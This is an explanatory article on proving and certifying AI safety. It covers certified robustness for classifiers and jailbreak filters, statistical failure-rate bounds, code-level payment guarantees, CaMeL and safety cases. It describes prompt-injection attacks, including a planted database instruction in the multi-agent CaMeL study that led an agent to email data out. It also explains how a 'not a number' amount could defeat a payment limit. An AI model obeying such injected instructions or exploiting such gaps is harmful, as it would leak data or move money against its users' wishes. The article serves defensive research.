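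The sentence filter comes closest to the pharmacy's problem, since one of its two versions handles medical questions. Its designers generated variants of a sentence by adding typos, changing words and paraphrasing, then used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. They then drew the smallest box containing all these embeddings. A proof shows that the filter gives the same label to every point in this box, but it does not cover the language model that computes the embeddings. The box can also miss new paraphrases and include sentences with a different meaning. A point in the box that gets a different label refutes the claim, but it may not matter in practice because it may not be the embedding of any sentence.

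These networks are far smaller than frontier language models. Leading developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the table. The properties are also much simpler than a rule about medical advice. Most concern one run of a network on inputs near a single example, whereas a chatbot runs its network once for every token of its reply.

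### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The method turns any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$. To classify a picture, $g$ adds noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in every pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.

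Suppose $f$ answers "dog" on a share $p_A$ of noisy copies, and any other answer on at most a share $p_B$. Then $g$ answers "dog" for every picture within distance $R$ of the original:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

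The guarantee holds because two overlapping clouds of noise contain many of the same pictures. If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance $d$, the cloud around it shifts too. In the worst case, every noisy copy on which $f$ does not answer "dog" lies on the side towards which the attacker moves. Even then, the share of "dog" answers is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

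This stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $R$.

For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the answer "dog", then $p_A$ is at least 0.90 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28, the radius is 0.64. If all 10,000 copies had got the answer "dog", the radius would have been 1.60, and the same result with 100,000 copies would raise it only to 1.91.

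Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one colour value in one pixel by up to 64 per cent of its full range. If the attacker instead changes all 150,528 colour values in a standard picture for the ImageNet classification task equally, each can move by less than half of one brightness level out of 255. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. The same smoothed classifier was right on 67 per cent of unaltered pictures, so the noise itself had already reduced its accuracy somewhat.

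The certificate guarantees, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the smoothed classifier $g$ gives the same label to every picture within distance 0.64 of the certified picture. It does not cover the original classifier $f$, and deploying $g$ requires thousands of runs of $f$ per picture.

A certified radius means little for text. A slightly brighter picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, but tokens are discrete, so a prompt can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. A developer can add noise to the token embeddings, but if no other token's embedding lies within the certified radius, the certificate covers only the original prompt.

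### Inserted and changed tokens

For text, counting edits is more natural. Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, erase-and-check, in 2023. It uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, and defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to get it past the filter.

Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt with its last token erased, then its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added 13 tokens, the version with 13 tokens erased is the original request. The attack therefore fails whenever the filter flags the original request, whatever the 13 tokens are. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts against endings of up to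 20 tokens, while about 94 per cent of harmless prompts still got through.

The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives this number for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 166,751 |
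| Scattered anywhere | 20 | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

More checks also mean more false alarms, because a single flag blocks the prompt. If the filter wrongly and independently flagged one harmless version in 1,000, it would block 2 per cent of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 84 per cent with 1,811. Errors on similar versions are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

Random deletion avoids checking every version. Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues developed it for malware detectors, also in 2023. It deletes each token with probability $p$, runs the filter on what remains, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. Suppose the filter flags a share $q$ of the shortened copies of a harmful request. If an attacker inserts, removes or replaces $d$ tokens, the share becomes at least

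$$q - (1 - p^d)$$

This is because the deletions remove every trace of the edits with probability $p^d$, in which case the filter receives an input it could equally have received without the attack. For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.98$, six edits leave the share at 51 per cent or more, so the majority still flags the request. Seven edits could lower the share to 46 per cent.

But the filter receives only a tenth of each request. About two tokens remain of a 20-token question, which is rarely enough to recognise a request for dangerous medical advice, so a $q$ of 0.98 is unrealistic. Computer programs are much longer and more repetitive. Huang and colleagues' detector had a certified accuracy of 91 per cent against edits of up to 128 bytes, which, by the formula, requires deleting more than 99 per cent of each file.

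SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's replies. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. In 2025 Adarsh Kumarappan and Ayushi Mehrotra weakened this assumption to allow a small probability that a damaged attack still works. The assumption suits machine-generated suffixes, which typos tend to break. The guarantee does not apply to a persuasive story in plain English, because the story still works with typos in it. A tester can check the assumption only on known attacks, so the guarantee is closer to a search claim than to a proof about every possible prompt.

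Erase-and-check doesn't require that assumption. With it, the pharmacy can say that if its filter flags a request with nothing added, the pharmacy will also block that request with up to 20 tokens added at the end.

But the number of edits doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. "Tell me to take ten grams of paracetamol" and "Tell me to take twenty 500 mg tablets of paracetamol" ask for the same overdose, but the second rewords the first rather than only adding tokens to it. A translation into Welsh keeps the meaning while changing nearly every token. Adding a single word can also make the request harmless, as in "Never tell me to take ten grams of paracetamol". If the method covers tokens added anywhere, it must block this sentence too, because erasing "Never" leaves a forbidden request.

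### Certificates over a written distribution of prompts

A tester can also limit the claim by writing a program that generates prompts and certifying the model's failure rate on those prompts. The pharmacy's program might choose a question template, a product, an age, a weight and a language at random, then add a few typos. It could produce billions of prompts, but the tester needs only a sample. The usual bound on a failure rate assumes independent draws from the stated distribution, and the program's prompts meet that assumption by construction.

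Isha Chaudhary and colleagues used this approach in 2024 to certify language models for bias. They took sets of prompts that were identical except for the group of people mentioned, such as men or women, and placed a random prefix in front. The prefixes came from one of three distributions: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks, or jailbreaks with small changes to their embeddings. For each set, they sampled 50 prefixes, checked whether the model's replies showed bias, and calculated a 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion. If none of $n$ samples fails, the interval for the failure rate runs from zero to

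$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

For 50 samples, the upper end of the interval is 7.1 per cent, slightly higher than the zero-failure bound because the interval also allows for error at its lower end. Lowering the upper end to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,700 samples.

The interval can also certify that a model is unsafe. Chengxiao Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues extended the method to whole conversations in 2025. They linked related questions in a graph and generated conversations by moving at random from one question to a linked one. For the worst of the frontier models they tested, the lower end of the interval was 70 per cent, so they had 95 per cent confidence that at least that share of conversations from the distribution would produce a reply their grader counted as catastrophic. Someone who wants to stop a release can use such a result directly, because it doesn't depend on what attackers will do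 later.

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a safety threshold instead of only measuring a failure rate. Suppose the pharmacy has a program that scores each reply for danger and withholds it if the score is above a threshold. The pharmacy collects $n$ messages, has the chatbot answer them and grades the replies. For each threshold, it counts the forbidden replies that would get through, $k$. It then picks the most permissive threshold for which

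$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

If the next message comes from the same source as the first $n$, the chance that the customer receives a forbidden reply is at most $\alpha$. With 999 graded messages and $\alpha$ set to 1 per cent, the threshold can let through at most nine forbidden replies. If $\alpha$ is one in 100,000, the pharmacy needs at least 99,999 graded messages, even if no forbidden reply gets through.

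The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of calibration messages, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses the target. A very strict threshold can meet the target by withholding nearly everything. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied a related method to factual errors by GPT-4. They split each answer into statements and removed the least certain ones. This let them keep most of the original text and guarantee, with a probability of 80 to 90 per cent, that what remained was correct. That probability is high enough to be useful in a writing assistant but too low for advice about overdoses.

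After 50 clean samples, the pharmacy can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 7.1 per cent of prompts from the published generator get a reply that its grader marks as forbidden. For the threshold, it can say that a new message from the same source as its calibration messages has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting a forbidden reply.

Neither sentence covers a customer who asks the same question in words the generator would never produce. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly raise the chance of a harmful reply. Adding paraphrases to the generator makes the claim cover more wordings, but the pharmacy still has to write down how common each kind of paraphrase is.

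### Proofs from a model's internals

Bound propagation treats every neuron alike. Someone who understands how a model computes its answers might find a shorter proof, much as an invariant shortens a proof about a sorting routine. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on small transformers that return the largest of several numbers. Four numbers, each from 0 to 63, give about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long.

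To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the model finds the largest number. Its attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and its output copies the number with the most weight. For each possible maximum, one can therefore calculate the worst effect that smaller numbers could have on the answer. Each calculation covers many inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and applied them to models from 151 training runs. Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, though a more faithful account of the model's workings led to tighter ones.

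The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A trained model follows its simple algorithm only approximately, and the small deviations have no pattern that a proof could summarise, so the proof has to assume they all push the answer in the wrong direction. In a model with many layers, these worst-case allowances build up, as the ranges do in interval bound propagation.

Later in 2024, Wilson Wu, Gross and colleagues applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. In both projects, a computer could easily have tested every input. The proofs show that understanding a model can replace some of the testing, but nobody has yet used such a proof to certify a model with too many inputs to test.

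A successful proof can show, for example, that a network gives the right answer on at least 95 per cent of all possible inputs. This claim needs no measure of closeness between inputs, because it covers the whole input set. But it only guarantees average accuracy, so an attacker may still find inputs that the network gets wrong.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers a larger model by again limiting certificates to small neighbourhoods of inputs. It checks whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the embeddings of a prompt change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. It had certified 54 per cent with a smaller safety factor, but tests then found wrong certificates. With the larger factor, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no errors.

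A safety factor chosen this way is evidence that the method is sound, but does not prove it. An accurate description of the result is "Our method certified that this next token stays the same for embedding changes of up to 0.002, and tests of the method found no wrong certificates." The embeddings of different GPT-2 tokens are usually much further apart than 0.002, so the certified neighbourhood typically contains no other prompt a customer could type.

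## Guarantees from the software around the model

Nobody can yet prove what a large language model will write, but its text can move money or delete files only if other software acts on it. That software is ordinary code, and developers can often prove what it will do with any text a model could produce. Certificates for a model hold only for certain inputs. A proof about the surrounding code holds for every input, but it covers only certain consequences of the model's text.

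### A payment rule that holds for every output

The pharmacy also has an AI assistant that reads its email and pays suppliers' invoices. Anyone can email the pharmacy, and some people will try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model in material it processes. The pharmacy wants its money to go only to its suppliers, and no more than £5,000 to leave the account each day. The assistant has no access to the bank. It can only submit a supplier's name and an amount in pounds to this function:

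```
PAYEES = {"Northern Wholesale": ACCOUNT_1, "Hill Medical": ACCOUNT_2}
paid_today = 0     # a timer resets this at midnight

def send_money(payee, amount):
    global paid_today
    if payee not in PAYEES: return "refused"
    if type(amount) is not int or amount <= 0: return "refused"
    if paid_today + amount > 5000: return "refused"
    paid_today = paid_today + amount
    bank_transfer(PAYEES[payee], amount)
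```

The function makes the transfer on its last line, after checking the payee, and takes the account number from the list, so every transfer goes to a listed account. Proving the daily limit requires the invariant that `paid_today` never exceeds 5,000. This is true at midnight, and each call either leaves the total unchanged or raises it to a number that the function has just checked against the limit.

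Neither argument depends on how the model behaves, so both hold for every email, every jailbreak and any model the pharmacy might switch to. Together they prove a universal claim about payments. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the function checks one request at a time and doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

Writing the proof also shows why the function requires whole numbers. Python has a special value, "not a number", and any check of whether it is larger or smaller than something returns false. Without the whole-number check, a request for that amount would pass the other checks and turn `paid_today` into "not a number" as well. The daily limit would then block nothing until midnight, and tests with ordinary amounts would not reveal the problem.

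The rule does not prevent every wrong payment. An email could still trick the assistant into paying Hill Medical £4,000 that the pharmacy owes to Northern Wholesale, or into paying one invoice twice. The pharmacy could add a check against its purchase orders, but then the guarantee would depend on staff entering the orders correctly.

The proof also assumes that:

- the assistant cannot reach the bank any other way, for instance by finding the password on a computer where it can run commands;
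- it cannot edit the list of payees;
- the function handles one request at a time, since two simultaneous requests could both pass the limit check before either changed the total.

Each of the other tools needs its own rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent confined to a sandbox that allows outgoing mail. An injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email.

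### Tracking where each value came from

The pharmacy's function does not check who prompted a payment. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design that does. It divides the work between two language models, an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a pharmacist types "Pay Northern Wholesale the amount on its latest invoice".

1. A privileged model sees the request but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and calls the payment function.
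2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the amount.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The amount gets a label showing that it came from an email, and so does anything calculated from it.
4. Before each tool call, rules written in ordinary Python check the labels and allow or refuse the call.

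An instruction hidden in the invoice can change the amount, but it cannot add a second payment, because the program was complete before either model saw the email. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a stricter rule for payments, under which neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source:

$$\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \lnot(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\bigr)$$

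$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every step of every possible run". This rule would block the pharmacist's request, because the amount comes from an email, but it would allow "Pay Northern Wholesale £340". Defences of this kind don't have to recognise an attack, but according to *AutoDojo* (2026) they do need a clean specification of what the agent is supposed to do.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. The protected system completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended one. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

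CaMeL can complete fewer tasks when the model is weaker and the rules are strict. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 17 tasks, both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked a plan that nobody had tampered with.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the privileged model's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite list of states and uses a model checker, software that examines every path through those states. The conversion assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so the check can reject a safe program. They could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules about tool calls this way. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who will have access to a file when the tool is called.

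Checking the whole plan can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as "no payment before a pharmacist approves it". In a test with seven unsafe plans, this check caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the test measures what the extension adds, not how often either system would stop a real attack.

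### Secure agents that form an insecure system

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack. The database holding the applications also contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

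The coordinator got the data from a database agent, and both treated it as untrusted. But the coordinator then pasted the summary into a sentence beginning "Send this summary to Julie" and passed the sentence to a third agent, which treated all of it as a request from its user. The third agent's privileged model therefore received the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. They tested the fix on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, running 949 attacks for each model and defence.

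| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 scores zero for successful attacks both with and without the two-channel defence. The result without the defence covers only the attacks in the benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. The argument for the two-channel defence also covers attacks nobody has tried, because untrusted text can influence which of the planned steps the system takes but cannot add new ones.

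The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding the second channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. These tests ran without rules about individual tool calls, so a rule like the one for payments would probably block more tasks.

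### World model, specification and verifier

A bank transfer is easy to describe in code, but most of the harm an AI system might do happens further away, in what people do with its output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees that extend to such effects. They argue that testing alone is not enough for powerful systems, and note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Their proposal has three parts:

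- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model for the pharmacy's payments consists of little more than the three assumptions above and the fact that the listed accounts belong to the suppliers, but one for medical advice would have to predict what customers do after reading a reply.

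A proof of this kind is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, that is only 37 per cent, but for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ it is 99.9 per cent.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also doubts that verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those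 beliefs explicit. That is a good answer where engineers can measure the relevant part of the world, as they can for an aircraft's controls.

The specification is the harder problem for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues note that theoretical definitions of harm exist, but that a robust formal rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice the system itself "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. Persuasion is also hard to specify, since the same message may manipulate one reader and inform another.

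Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the model less freedom. The pharmacy could let its chatbot choose only from 200 replies that a pharmacist has approved, with ordinary code blocking anything else. No customer could then receive a sentence recommending an overdose, whatever the model did. But the chatbot could still give the approved reply about adults to someone asking about a child, much as the payment assistant could pay the wrong supplier. This method also doesn't suit an open-ended assistant, which is useful because it can write sentences that nobody has approved in advance.

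### Cheaper proofs and the same specifications

Until recently, writing a machine-checked proof for even a short program could take an expert weeks, so few companies did it. Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, announced in October 2026, suggest that the effort required is falling quickly. As with proof-carrying code, people have to trust only the program that checks a proof, not the model that writes it.

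This makes it more realistic to verify all the code between a model and its tools. CaMeL's interpreter is an obvious candidate. Its guarantee so far rests on an argument about the design. Nikolaou and colleagues report that CaMeL's inventors listed the lack of formal treatment as a limitation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that features of Python, such as dynamic typing, make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

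Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to decide what to prove. Claude proved properties such as not crashing, which almost every program should have whatever its purpose, but the pharmacy's payment rule depends on whom the pharmacy wants to pay. A proof checker would accept a proof that every transfer goes to a listed account even if the program paid each invoice twice or never paid at all.

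Language models can also help write specifications. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' experiments, a model turned a user's request into rules, choosing from ten fixed forms such as "$b$ may happen only after $a$" and "$a$ must eventually lead to $b$". Ordinary code then rejected any rule that mentioned a nonexistent tool and translated the rest into logic. This prevents malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still be wrong. If the pharmacist wants approval before each payment and the model proposes approval afterward, the verifier will enforce the model's rule.

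Someone who understands the purpose therefore still has to review the specification. This is practical for a page of rules about payments. There is no accepted specification of harmful advice or manipulation to review, so making proofs easier to produce has made little difference there.

### Putting a proof and test results into one argument

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine several kinds of claim. The pharmacy's case for its payment assistant might have three parts:

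- A proof about the code shows that every payment goes to a listed supplier and that the total never exceeds £5,000 a day.
- A rate claim comes from 3,000 invoices drawn at random from past emails. The assistant handled all of them correctly, so its error rate is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.
- A search claim records that ten hired attackers each spent a week sending emails and never caused a wrong payment.

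If the assistant pays 2,400 invoices a year, the rate claim allows an average of 2.4 wrong payments. The proof shows that none of them can exceed £5,000. Together, the test and the proof let the pharmacy conclude that wrong payments will average less than £12,000 a year, which it could not conclude from either one alone.

The conclusion also assumes, without support from either of them, that next year's emails will resemble the sample. If a dishonest supplier finds wording that always works, the rate claim no longer applies. Only the proof then limits the loss, to £5,000 a day, which comes to about £1.8 million over a year if nobody notices.

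The search claim is meant to suggest that such an attack is unlikely, but it does so only if real attackers are no better than the ten the pharmacy hired. Even then, as with the ten pharmacists, the upper limit on similar attackers' success rate is 26 per cent. A weekly check of the accounts would probably strengthen the argument more, because it would limit the loss to £35,000 if staff always spot a wrong payment.

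However rigorous the proof is, someone who is 80 per cent sure of a linking assumption cannot use the argument to justify being 90 per cent sure of its conclusion. The multi-agent attack on CaMeL exploited a linking assumption that had not been stated. Each agent's guarantee was sound, but the system also depended on agents passing each other only trustworthy instructions.

Another common linking assumption is that safeguards fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in $n^2$. If the pharmacy's model obeys one injected instruction in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one in 1,000, independence means that one in a million gets past both. But if the wording that gets past the model also gets past the filter, the true rate could be one in 1,000. Attackers will push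 the rate toward that figure by reusing wording that works.

### What three state laws require developers to publish

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 is in force, and the relevant duties are in section 22757.12 of the state's *Business and Professions Code*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to publish a framework from 2028.

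| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | yes | yes, "in detail" | yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | yes | yes | yes |
| Pay for an annual independent audit | no | no | yes, from 2028 |
| Publish a numerical claim about risk | no | no | no |

The laws are similar partly because New York rewrote its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original law wasn't specific enough and had it revised to match California's more closely.

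In all three states, the framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors. The summaries must give the results of the assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could comply by reporting only a search claim, for example that its red team spent 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none.

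The laws set numerical thresholds for how severe a catastrophe must be, but not for how likely one may be. In New York and Illinois, the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that occasionally recommended an overdose to a customer would fall well below it.

All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that chooses to publish a failure rate therefore needs reasonable grounds for it. Vague statements are harder to prove false, so the laws may give developers a reason to avoid publishing numbers.

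New York's regulator could change this, since the act lets it add publication requirements that it thinks would help safety and transparency. The Illinois audit is less likely to produce a number. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), in practice this means compliance with the company's own standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass by meeting them.
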